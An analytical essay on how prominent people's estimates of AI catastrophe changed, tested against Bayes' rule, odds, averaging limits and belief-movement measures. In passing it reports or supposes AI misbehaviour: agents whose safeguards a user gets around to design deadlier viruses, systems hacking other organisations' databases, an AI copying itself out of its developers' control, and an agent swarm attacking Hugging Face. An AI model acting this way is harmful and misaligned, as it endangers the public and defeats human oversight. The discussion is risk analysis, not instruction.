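Two people with the same estimate can properly change it by different amounts in response to the same news. Suppose one person uses the chain above, giving 0.8 to superhuman AI and 0.4 to dangerous goals, while another gives 0.4 to superhuman AI and 0.8 to dangerous goals. The other steps are the same, so both start at 11.2%. If they become certain that superhuman AI is coming and change nothing else, the first person's estimate rises to 14% and the second's to 28%.

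A single event can also make one step more likely and another less likely. If an AI system escaped its controls and caused visible damage, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, which should raise the estimate. The damage might also frighten governments into acting, which should lower it. Two people who agree about what happened could therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions, depending on which effect they think is larger.

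## Whose estimates have changed, and what reasons did they give?

Few people who change their estimate explain which step of the argument they now see differently. The public usually gets two percentages from two interviews, often in answer to different questions. One exception is Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, who put probabilities on a list of claims and published his working twice, about a year apart. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gives the second calculation. Noah Smith, an economist and popular blogger, also explained his change at length. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and gives a p(doom) of about 50% himself, questioned him about it for most of an hour in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*.

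| Person | Earlier | Later | Event and period | Stated reason | Same thing both times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose** | | | | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% (2023) | 10–20% (Dec 2024) | Catastrophic consequences, no period; then extinction within 30 years | Progress faster than expected | No |
| Paul Christiano | 15% (Apr 2023) | 15% (Sept 2026) | Takeover by AI that humans build, no deadline; then catastrophic loss of control within 3 years | None reported with the figure | No |
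| Noah Smith | About 1% (late 2025, as he recalled it) | About 10% (early 2026) | Collapse of civilisation; then collapse or extinction | People could misuse AI agents to make a virus | Nearly |
| Liam Robins | 3.38% (June 2025) | 17.42% (Aug 2026) | Doom by 2040; then apparently by 2050 | Mostly a change of method | Nearly |
| Joseph Carlsmith | About 5% (2021) | Over 10% (May 2022) | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None reported with the figure | Yes |
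| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (2021) | Over 80% (Dec 2023) | Unspecified | None reported with the figure | Unclear |
| **Fell** | | | | | |
| Author of a forum post | 5% ("a couple of years ago") | 1% | Unspecified | More time to regulate, less concentrated industry, public hostility to AI | Unclear |
| **Little or no clear change** | | | | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (Dec 2024) | 10% (Sept 2026) | Extinction within 30 years; then within 10 | The danger looks closer | No |
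| Dario Amodei | 10–25% (2023) | 25% (Sept 2025) | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation; then things going "really, really badly" | None reported with the figure | Roughly |
| Liron Shapira | About 50% (June 2025) | 50% (later interview) | AI kills everyone within our lifetimes | None needed | Apparently |
| "15", founder of 15.ai | Under 1% | Under 1% (Sept 2026) | Extinction by 2100 | Expects people to keep intervening | Apparently |

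The table has only one fall, but that doesn't show that people rarely become less worried. Someone who becomes less worried may stop writing about AI risk, and a rise is more newsworthy.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he first gave a figure that year, putting the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%. In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported that he had raised his estimate to a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, and that he warned the technology was changing "much faster" than expected.

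When asked whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance, Hinton said "Not really, 10% to 20%." The headline is defensible, since the top of the new range is twice the old figure. But he had already given 10% to 20% at METR in June 2024, so if he did become more worried, it was by then, and events in the second half of the year can't explain the rise.

Hinton's next widely reported figure came on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate". Because the presenter suggested the number, his answer is weaker evidence than a figure he had volunteered. But 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿*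 (2026) reports that he called an estimate of 1% silly.

He also said that the catastrophe could be ten years away or less. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, and then 10 to 20.

A change in timing could account for all of the difference between Hinton's 10% to 20% risk within thirty years and his later 10% within ten. The later figure is a good deal worse if every decade is equally dangerous, but he may now expect more of the same total risk to come early. Suppose his total stayed at 15%. If he once expected a third of that risk to fall in the first ten years and now expects two-thirds to, his ten-year figure doubles from 5% to 10%. This fits his next estimate, in October 2026, which was again 10% to 20%, this time for the coming decades.

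Hinton's unchanged overall estimate is a little odd given his other opinions. He thinks countries will eventually cooperate to stop AI from replacing humanity, since they all want to survive, and that the question is whether they will do it in time. Having less time should then make the catastrophe more likely as well as earlier. Perhaps something else reassured him by about the same amount, but he hasn't said what.

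A simpler explanation is that Hinton doesn't calculate the number. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton answered that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen, not to predict anything, and that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Here Hinton concedes part of Huang's point. A number chosen to convey seriousness can still rule out 1%, but we can't learn much from a move from 10% to 15%.

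His other predictions are easier to check. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that he expects AI's "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, meaning something like a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brings down the global payments system for a week. He thinks humanity would recover and most world leaders would come to their senses. He also says he isn't a doomer. In Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he described the result of failing to manage the risks as mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor and a broken society, not extinction.

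### Paul Christiano

By November 2026, Christiano was one of the people frightening Hinton. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that he goes to Christiano's talks, hears that it could happen in the next 18 months, and finds this terrifying. Hinton gives weight to other people's opinions in his public estimate, so hearing this should change the estimate even if he has seen no new evidence himself.

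Christiano's figures need careful comparison because the second is conditional. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In November he said that an AI takeover is something like a coin flip if AI companies build as fast as they can. By takeover he means that AI systems, not humans, decide what happens on Earth.

The coin flip is poor evidence that Paul Christiano has changed his mind, even though it is much higher than the 22% chance of takeover in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. The 22% allowed for precautions against takeover. In 2023 he also said that with no effort to avoid takeover, the risk from systems that humans build would be more like 50%. The coin flip assumes that companies build as fast as they can, which is not quite the same as nobody making any effort, but is much closer to that than to the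 precautions behind the 22%.

Christiano's 15% is better evidence of a change, even though he gave the same number in 2023. The 2023 estimate was for the chance that systems built by humans would *ever* take over. He now gives about the same chance of something very similar happening by late 2029. The two estimates are consistent only if he expects almost no risk after that date, which seems unlikely, so he has probably become more worried.

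### Noah Smith

In December 2025 Smith told Shapira that he put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%. When they spoke again early in 2026, Smith said he would have given perhaps 1% for the collapse of civilisation, and that he now gave about 10% for extinction or collapse. The tenfold rise in Shapira's title compares the 10% with the 1%. Comparing the 10% with the 0.1% would give a hundredfold rise, mostly because the 0.1% covered only extinction.

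Smith had been thinking about superintelligence, which he calls a "computer god". He thought it would have little reason to kill us, and he still thinks so. He now worries about AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out long tasks on a user's instructions. He had expected agents this capable to have more stable goals. Instead, they will make a website or set up a shell company for whoever asks. He expects AI to go from chatbot to genie to god, and he thinks the genie is the most dangerous stage because it will grant anyone's wish.

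In Smith's main scenario, an angry teenager decides that humanity doesn't deserve to live. He gets around his AI agents' safeguards and tells them to set up a company, design versions of the COVID virus that are far deadlier and take longer to cause symptoms, and order them from a laboratory. Then he spreads them in public places. In Smith's second scenario, an agent does something similar by accident after misunderstanding an instruction.

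Superintelligence still accounts for only about 1% of Smith's 10% estimate. The other nine points come from deliberate misuse, which his earlier estimate left out. Someone who already counts misuse should not raise their estimate just because Smith has started to count it.

To find out how much of the change came from events, Shapira asked Smith what he would have said a year earlier. Smith answered, "Well, probably about ten percent, I think." Shapira said he had thought they were announcing a big update. Smith then clarified that he would have said 10% if someone had shown him what today's agents are like.

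That would make the rise a response to evidence. But a few minutes later he agreed with Shapira's summary that he had been so busy dismissing the superintelligence scenario that he had neglected the others. He could have corrected that in 2025 without any new information, since he already believed that a virus was the most likely way to kill everyone. Both explanations are probably partly true. To the extent that he had neglected other scenarios, his 1% was too low when he held it, and we can learn little from the rise about how AI changed in the meantime.

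The way he settled on 10% is harder to defend. He asked several of the best chatbots for an estimate, and their answers started at 1.5%. He then "badgered" them, as he puts it, with one reason after another for a higher estimate until they reached about 10%, and he couldn't get them to go much higher. This shows how far pressure in one direction could move their estimates. He would have learned more by also testing how far he could push the estimates down.

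He also looked at a 2023 survey of people in the field, whose answers clustered around 0% and 10%, and concluded that we should act as if the second group is right. That may be a sensible way to decide on precautions, but it doesn't give a probability. If he thought the two groups were equally likely to be right, his estimate would be about 5%.

Smith was much better at saying what would change his mind. Evidence that it will always be extremely hard to engineer such a virus would lower his estimate, even if his beliefs about AI stayed the same. So would evidence that agents' safeguards are very hard to get around. Learning of a new way for AI to kill people would raise his estimate. He admits he is no expert in biology, so an expert could change his estimate a lot.

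More surprisingly, he becomes less worried when agents disobey. An agent that doesn't always do as it is told might refuse to help a murderous user, and companies and governments can take its misbehaviour as a warning while the damage is still small. His reaction makes sense for someone who mainly fears people, but the first reason carries little weight for someone who mainly fears the AI.

It isn't clear how much of Smith's 10% is existential catastrophe. He expects some people to survive a collapse but doesn't know whether they could rebuild. Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse that humanity never recovers from, but Smith declined to give a number.

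### Liam Robins

Robins's earlier estimate circulates as both 2.76% and 3.38% because he revised it. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave the lower figure on 12 June 2025, then updated the post to 3.38% on 23 June. *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate he and Shapira recorded soon afterwards, gives the reason. Robins had read Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment" and cut his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. His later rise should be measured from 3.38%, the starting point he also uses.

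Robins borrowed his method from Shapira, who lists eleven claims that a person might rely on to reject AI doom. He gave a probability to each claim except the last, treating two of the claims as one, and combined the probabilities.

| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (he used 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
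| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| Development is safe, and progress manageable (he read this as: people could spot a misaligned AGI and stop it) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| People can work out how to align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| Once they do, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Misaligned superintelligence would spare us | 1% | 1% |
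| Believing in AI doom is bad reasoning | No figure | No figure |

He changed only three of the estimates. He became more confident that AGI will arrive by 2040 because agents had improved a great deal and AI had produced breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He became more doubtful that intelligence leads to goodness because more capable systems had still done things that their own outputs described as wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases, though he called this weak evidence. But the same sort of incident made him more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned AI, because companies and officials had reacted to the warnings.

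If the first two changes enter his calculation as plain multipliers, they alone would have raised his estimate from 37.5% to about 51%. His greater optimism about stopping a misaligned AI lowered it to 42.22%. He calls this figure his inside view, which corresponds to what earlier sections called an independent impression.

His inside view moved by less than five percentage points during a year of dramatic AI news. Nearly all of the rise in his headline figure came from the next stage, where he adjusts for outside considerations.

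In 2025 he had made three adjustments. He multiplied by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seemed unworried. Together these cut his figure by a factor of eleven:

37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.38%.

He called the three multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds for 37.5% are 0.6. Multiplying them by the same three numbers gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. His estimate was about a third too low because he had multiplied the probability instead of the odds.

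In the debate, Shapira persuaded him to weaken the adjustments to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. That raised his estimate to 8%, although he said his gut feeling was still about 5%. His 2026 post starts from 3.38% and leaves out the 8%, so part of the rise it describes had already happened within weeks because of Shapira's argument.

By August 2026 he had dropped two of the adjustments. He no longer thought that past doomsday prophets, who were mostly cranks and zealots, made a fair comparison with leading AI researchers. He also noted that nobody could be around to remember an earlier human extinction. He called his trust in insiders "incredibly politically naive", because people can see a danger and go ahead anyway. Many insiders had also begun to speak up, so this part of his change of mind was partly a response to events.

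He kept the superforecasters but gave them 60% of the weight, down from what he describes as 80%. One reason was that they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it achieved one. Their median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his new figure is

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Robins acknowledges that most of the 14-point rise in his estimate came from his new method. His old inside view of 37.5% would have given 15.5% under the new method, and his new inside view of 42.22% would have given 3.8% under the old one. The changes to the eleven claims therefore explain between 0.4 and 1.9 points of the rise.

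He was right to stop treating the three adjustments as independent, and that the old insiders' silence had been weak evidence. But his new method is just as sensitive to a choice that he calls largely arbitrary. If he had left the superforecasters' weight at 80% instead of lowering it to 60%, he would have got 9.1%. He also mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the 60% weight, gives 4.9%, which is slightly below what his 2025 numbers give when calculated correctly.

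He also averages estimates of different things. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity, which is not the same as doom. The mismatch hardly changes his total, because their 0.88% contributes only about half a percentage point. Their estimate affects the total mainly by diluting his own 42.22%.

His conclusion has also matched his intuition before. Before he calculated anything in 2025, he believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and he warned readers that landing in the middle of that range was a red flag for confirmation bias. In the debate he said that his 95% error bars would run from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%, a range that includes both 3.38% and 17.42%. Robins's posts are valuable because anyone can redo the sums, and doing so suggests that he changed his mind much more about whom to trust than about AI.

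### A fall from 5% to 1%

The only estimate here that fell comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post called "My AI vibes are shifting". Its author had become a bit less worried over a couple of years and put the change at "perhaps (vibewise)" from 5% to 1%. The author wrote the post in about half an hour and warned that it might be very wrong.

It lists eleven considerations, of which five point to less risk, three point to more, and three could go either way. One of the five is that people have often expected the end of the world and have nearly always been wrong. That may be a good reason for a low estimate, but it was just as true two years earlier, so it can't explain a fall in the estimate unless the author had only just thought of it.

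The other four reassuring considerations are about things that had changed:

- Forecasts of AGI seemed to be moving later, which would leave more time for regulation.
- Revenue was spreading across many companies, so governments could more easily keep any one of them from dominating.
- Spreading revenue also made it harder for any company to justify enormous spending on data centres.
- The public was coming to dislike AI, and would support reasons to slow it down.

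Going from 5% to 1% cuts the odds by a factor of about five. If these four reasons were independent and nothing pushed the other way, each would have to cut the odds by about a third. That is a large effect for each to have, especially as two follow from the same fact. The author also thought that conflict between the United States and China was raising the risk. A commenter made a similar complaint, asking why all these considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%.

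The direction of the change is easier to defend than its size. If AGI is further away and voters are turning against AI, the chance of a catastrophe in the near future should fall. But the case for AGI being further away has since weakened. By August 2026 Robins thought there was a 95% chance that AGI would arrive by 2040, and forecasters shortened their timelines again that November.

### Dan Hendrycks and Dario Amodei

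The largest rise in the table is also the least explained. Lists of p(doom) figures put Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, at over 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years before. In odds, this is at least a sixteenfold increase, from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour. The lists don't include his definition of doom, a time frame or his reasons for the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during those two years, but without a statement from Hendrycks, we can't tell whether they changed his mind.

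In 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He may have moved to the top of his old range, or rounded the same belief differently for a different audience. The two descriptions are about equally vague, so there is no good reason to report a change, though the figures look like a rise if a journalist quotes only the bottom of the first range.

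### People who stayed where they were

Shapira gave a p(doom) of about 50% in mid-2025 and again in *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*. He told Robins that he considers anything from 10% to 90% sane and sees little value in arguing over 20% versus 60%. Someone who uses such broad categories can hear a lot of news without changing their estimate. That is fine if the news is roughly what they expected, but it means Shapira's steady 50% isn't evidence that nothing important happened.

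At the other end of the scale, the programmer known as 15, who founded the speech-generation site 15.ai, wrote in September 2026 that his estimate was still below 1%. He was impressed by a new AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but didn't accept the doomsday "hype" around it. He expects that humanity will always find ways to intervene, however advanced AI becomes. On that view, a more capable model is no reason to change the estimate, but a serious accident that people saw coming and failed to stop would be.

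## How far should new evidence move an estimate?

Raising an estimate from 1% to 10% takes much stronger evidence than raising it from 10% to 20%, even though the two increases are about the same size in percentage points. Bayes' rule, the theorem for how a probability should change in response to evidence, lets us calculate how much stronger the evidence must be.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is then

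new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone at 10% learns that an AI system has copied itself out of its developers' control. She thinks there was a 60% chance of such an incident by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so her odds go from 1/9 to 1/6 and her probability rises to about 14%.

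The rule also works in reverse, giving the ratio that a change of mind implies. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, from 1/99 to 1/9.

| Person | Change | Likelihood ratio | Highest possible chance of that evidence if no catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Smith | 1% to 10% | 11 | 9% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, taking the top of his new range | 10% to 20% | 2.25 | 44% |
| Dan Hendrycks | 20% to 80% | 16 | 6% |
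| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% to 10% | 2.1 | 47% |
| Liam Robins, published estimate | 3.38% to 17.42% | 6.0 | 17% |
| Liam Robins, independent impression | 37.5% to 42.22% | 1.2 | 82% |

The last column follows because no evidence can be more than 100% likely, even if a catastrophe is coming. So to multiply the odds by 11, a person has to see something that had at most a one-in-eleven chance of happening if things were going to turn out fine, and Hendrycks had to see something even less likely.

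Each ratio covers everything the person learned between the two dates. Four independent facts with a ratio of 2 each would be enough for Hendrycks, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Four articles about the same incident would not be enough, because they count as one fact.

### Today's estimate as an average

Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) shortly after the release of GPT-4, when many people who had not worried about AI began to. In the essay, Carlsmith considers someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Today's estimate should then be

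0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The same reasoning works for any piece of news. Writing *D* for doom and *E* for the news,

P(*D*) = P(*E*) × P(*D* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*D* | not *E*).

Once the person learns whether *E* is true, their estimate becomes either P(*D* | *E*) or P(*D* | not *E*). So the right-hand side is the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, and it has to equal their current estimate.

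An estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall. The person in the example has an 80% chance of raising their estimate by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32.

The rule also limits the chance people can give to a large rise in their own estimate. If someone at 2% thought she had a 15% chance of being at 20% later, those futures alone would add 0.15 × 20% = 3% to her average future estimate, already more than her current 2%. The most she can give is a 10% chance, and only if her estimate falls to zero in every other future. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

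The limit holds for *ever* reaching 20%, not just for being there on a particular date. If she stopped following the news as soon as her estimate hit 20%, her final estimate would still have to average 2% across all possible futures, so she could stop there in at most one in ten of them.

These limits are very tight for people with extreme views. Yann LeCun put the risk below 0.01%, so he should have given at most a 1% chance to ever reaching 1%. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% is the mirror image, and leaves at most a 1% chance that he will ever come down to 99%. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at one in five million. If an impressive GPT-6 would bring a person with that number up to 1%, they must have given such a model less than a one in 50,000 chance. (Thorstad later called his number too generous. He also doubts that estimating the risk is sound method,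 which Carlsmith suspects is their real disagreement.)

The rule also applies to people who are waiting for others to be convinced. Say a sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if a journal like *Nature* published the argument for AI risk, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will. Then the sceptic's estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

### Worrying in advance

Carlsmith says that anyone who can foresee that better AI will frighten them should be worried now, in proportion to how likely that AI is. He thinks people fail to do this because they can accept a conclusion without feeling that it is real. Someone thinking about GPT-6 from a distance might put the chance of doom at 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. If they see an 80% chance that it will be scary smart, their overall estimate is 18%. But if meeting a scary smart model would actually move them to 50%,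 their overall estimate should already be 42%.

In principle this inconsistency could cost money. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% thinks a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom is worth $20, so they would agree now to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. If it does, they will think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

For years Carlsmith took his lack of fear as a reason to doubt the arguments. He gives it less weight now, because his gut feelings have reacted to things he fully expected. In April 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that experiments like this were coming, and he hadn't doubted it, so he had learned almost nothing from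 the picture and had no reason to change his mind.

A forum post from 2026, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes a similar experience. The author had found Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, but they didn't feel very real until a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Someone who accepted those arguments in 2022 should have expected serious incidents at some point. Unless this one was worse or earlier than they would have predicted, their estimate should already have accounted for most of it.

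The advice assumes that the later fear will be reasonable, but it may not be. A person with a flying phobia knows they will be terrified on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because of it. Carlsmith says whether to trust the later fear is a judgement call. He mostly trusts his future self, who will have more information, and says he should do the same if his future self turns out to be less afraid.

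He also applied this reasoning to his own estimate. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the dangerous kind of AI would be developed by then at 65%. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were developed. But he expected that if he faced billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be much more scared than an 8% chance would warrant.

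#### When a predictable rise is fine

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect their estimates to move towards what they already believe. So someone who thinks doom is unlikely should expect to become calmer over the years. If they keep getting more worried, something may be wrong with their estimate.

There is an important exception, which he credits to Katja Grace, an AI researcher. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. There will be a sign a mile ahead if there is no waterfall. They are therefore 80% sure that they will see no sign and that their estimate will rise to 10%. They can predict this rise even though they expect to survive.

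Many people with moderate views about AI think superhuman AI is likely, but probably safe. They should expect to get more worried as it approaches, but only up to a point. If Carlsmith had learned only that the dangerous kind of AI was certain to arrive, his 5% estimate would have risen to about 8%. To get above 10%, he needed either other evidence or a correction to his old estimate.

One reader of the essay objected that a reasonable estimate can move away from the truth for years. If someone believes there is a 1% risk every year until 2050 and none afterward, their estimate falls each year that nothing happens, even if the catastrophe comes in 2049. So the direction of a trend is weak evidence about whether someone is reasoning well.

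Another reader argued that recent progress had been hard to foresee. In 2018 OpenAI claimed that the computing power used to train AI was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so a careful person could conclude that the growth, and progress with it, would have to stop by then. The real doubling time was more like six to ten months, so the growth could last longer. Someone who had relied on OpenAI's figure could reasonably have been surprised by GPT-4.

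Another commenter raised the example of financial markets, where expectations about interest rates seem to have shifted in predictable ways. People who are still learning how a slow process behaves can produce this pattern without making a mistake. The averaging rule applies to what a person expects given their own beliefs at the time, so a series of rises that looks predictable on a chart afterwards may not have been predictable to them.

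### Estimates that swing back and forth

You can test whether someone changes their mind too much without knowing what evidence they saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement by squaring each change in a person's estimate and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimate, so uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

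To prove this, call today's estimate *p* and tomorrow's *q*. Since *q* equals *p* on average, the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². Uncertainty starts at *p* − *p*² and ends, on average, at *p* minus the average of *q*², so its average fall is also the average of *q*² minus *p*².

In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and her movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875.

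If someone's estimate of AI catastrophe goes 10%, 30%, 10%, 30%, 10%, each change is 0.2 and the four squared changes add up to 0.16. The initial uncertainty was 0.09, which is the movement to expect, on average, from 10% to finding out for certain. This person has already moved nearly twice that much and is no closer to certainty than at the start.

A single path like this still proves little, because the 0.09 is only an average and some reasonable people will see evidence that points one way and then the other. For a person who starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement has to exceed 1.64 before an observer can be 95% confident that something is wrong. That would take more than forty swings of this size, though Augenblick and Rabin expect the true threshold to be lower.

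One of the comments on Carlsmith's essay used the limits on future estimates to put a cap on repeated swings, and the same method works here. A reasonable person at 10% has at most a one-in-three chance of reaching 30%. From 30%, the chance of falling back to 10% is at most 7/9, because the probability of *no* catastrophe has to rise from 70% to 90%. The chance of doing both twice is at most

(1/3 × 7/9)² ≈ 6.7%.

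So as many as one in fifteen people who reason perfectly could follow this path. That is some reason for suspicion, but journalists tend to pick people whose estimates change a lot, and the estimates may be answers to different questions.

Some movement is just noise. Paul Christiano said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Measured as the sum of squared changes, that is a movement of 0.13 in two days, more than half the 0.25 expected in going from 50% to certainty. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that such swings happen because people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their number depends on what they happen to be thinking about. If that is right, an average of several days' answers would be better than any one of them.

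The test is more useful for groups, where good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Across a large panel of forecasters, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than there should have been.

It can't show that one person has changed their mind too little. An estimate that climbs from 50% to 100% in fifty one-point steps has a movement of only 0.005, yet it can be reasonable. For example, a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe becomes slightly more likely to win with each day without one. So Liron Shapira's steady 50% doesn't prove that he is ignoring the news.

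### New facts and new arguments

People also change their minds because they think of something new. Bayes' rule is poorly suited to this, since the standard theory assumes that people already see all the consequences of their beliefs. An argument that is valid now was also valid last year, so it isn't clear what likelihood ratio to give it.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, counting only an AI takeover because it hasn't occurred to her that people could use AI to engineer a disease. When she thinks of it, she adds 9 percentage points. Her odds have risen elevenfold because her old estimate left out a risk, so there is no point in looking for a one-in-eleven surprise to explain the change.

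Carlsmith makes fun of applying Bayesian theory too strictly. He imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰, and their questioner accuses them of being a bad Bayesian. The accusation is silly because nobody has worked-out expectations about their own next thought.

For the same reason, Carlsmith warns people against keeping a new estimate low to make it look consistent with an old one. A sceptic who said one in five million and now thinks 20% may have been wrong the first time, and should say "oops" and change the estimate. Carlsmith isn't sure that the evidence he saw after 2021 justified more than doubling his own estimate, and he accepts that his earlier 5% may simply have been a mistake.

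This seems right, but it doesn't justify ignoring the averaging rule. If someone knows that she hasn't read the best arguments on the other side, and that they will probably move her estimate, she can move it part of the way before reading them.

The distinction between facts and arguments matters most when you hear about someone else's change of mind. A fact can move anyone who didn't know it, but an argument should move only people who hadn't already considered it and who find it convincing. Asking what the person would have said a year ago, with plenty of time to think but no news from the future, can help show which was responsible. Shapira asked Smith almost exactly this. Smith replied that more thought and more information can push an estimate either way, and didn't give a number.

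### Five checks

Before treating a revised estimate as evidence about AI, it is worth asking five questions.

1. Is it the same quantity? If the event, period or conditions have changed, or if only one of the figures includes other people's opinions, the likelihood ratio between them means nothing.

2. Is there new evidence? A new argument or a better method can be a good reason to change a number, but it isn't news about AI.

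3. Was the evidence unexpected? In the GPT-6 example, a scary smart model takes the estimate from 42% to 50%, a ratio of 1.4. If the person had given such a model a 20% chance instead of 80%, they would have started at 18%, and the same news would have had a ratio of 4.6.

4. How diagnostic is it? Evidence can be very surprising and still be equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. People are also bad at judging strength: Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A minor incident that everyone is talking about is an obvious risk.

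5. Has the person already counted it through other people's opinions? Suppose two friends at 10% read the same report, and each correctly goes to 20%. Each then hears that the other has moved, takes this as fresh evidence of the same strength, and goes to 36%. They have counted one report twice.

#### Noah Smith: 1% to 10%

The ratio of 11 starts from the 1% that Smith recalled for the collapse of civilisation, not from his earlier 0.1% for extinction alone. The 1% is itself uncertain, because he came up with it after he had changed his mind.

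Smith did have new evidence. In 2023 he thought language models could kill people only by persuading or teaching someone to do it. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says his big mistake was not realising that the same models could write code, and so could carry out a plan themselves. But he adds that he probably should have realised it, since code is just another language.

Some of his other evidence was old. He cites a test of practical laboratory problems on which virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. *Time* had reported these results almost a year before he wrote, and well before he gave Shapira the 0.1%. He blames the gloomy tone of an earlier post on his rabbit's illness, but says his greater worry about catastrophe is real.

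If the agents' arrival explains the whole rise, he must have given them a chance of at most 10% beforehand. If he had considered the question in 2025 and given agents this capable and obedient an even chance, his estimate then should have been halfway between 1% and 10%, or 5.5%. The news would account for the rise from 5.5% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 1.9, and the rise from 1% to 5.5% would be a correction to his old estimate.

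An even chance may be too high. He told Shapira he was surprised by how long an agent could work alone while sticking to a human's objective, which is a more specific development than AI getting better. If he had given that development a 20% chance, the news would have had a ratio of 3.9.

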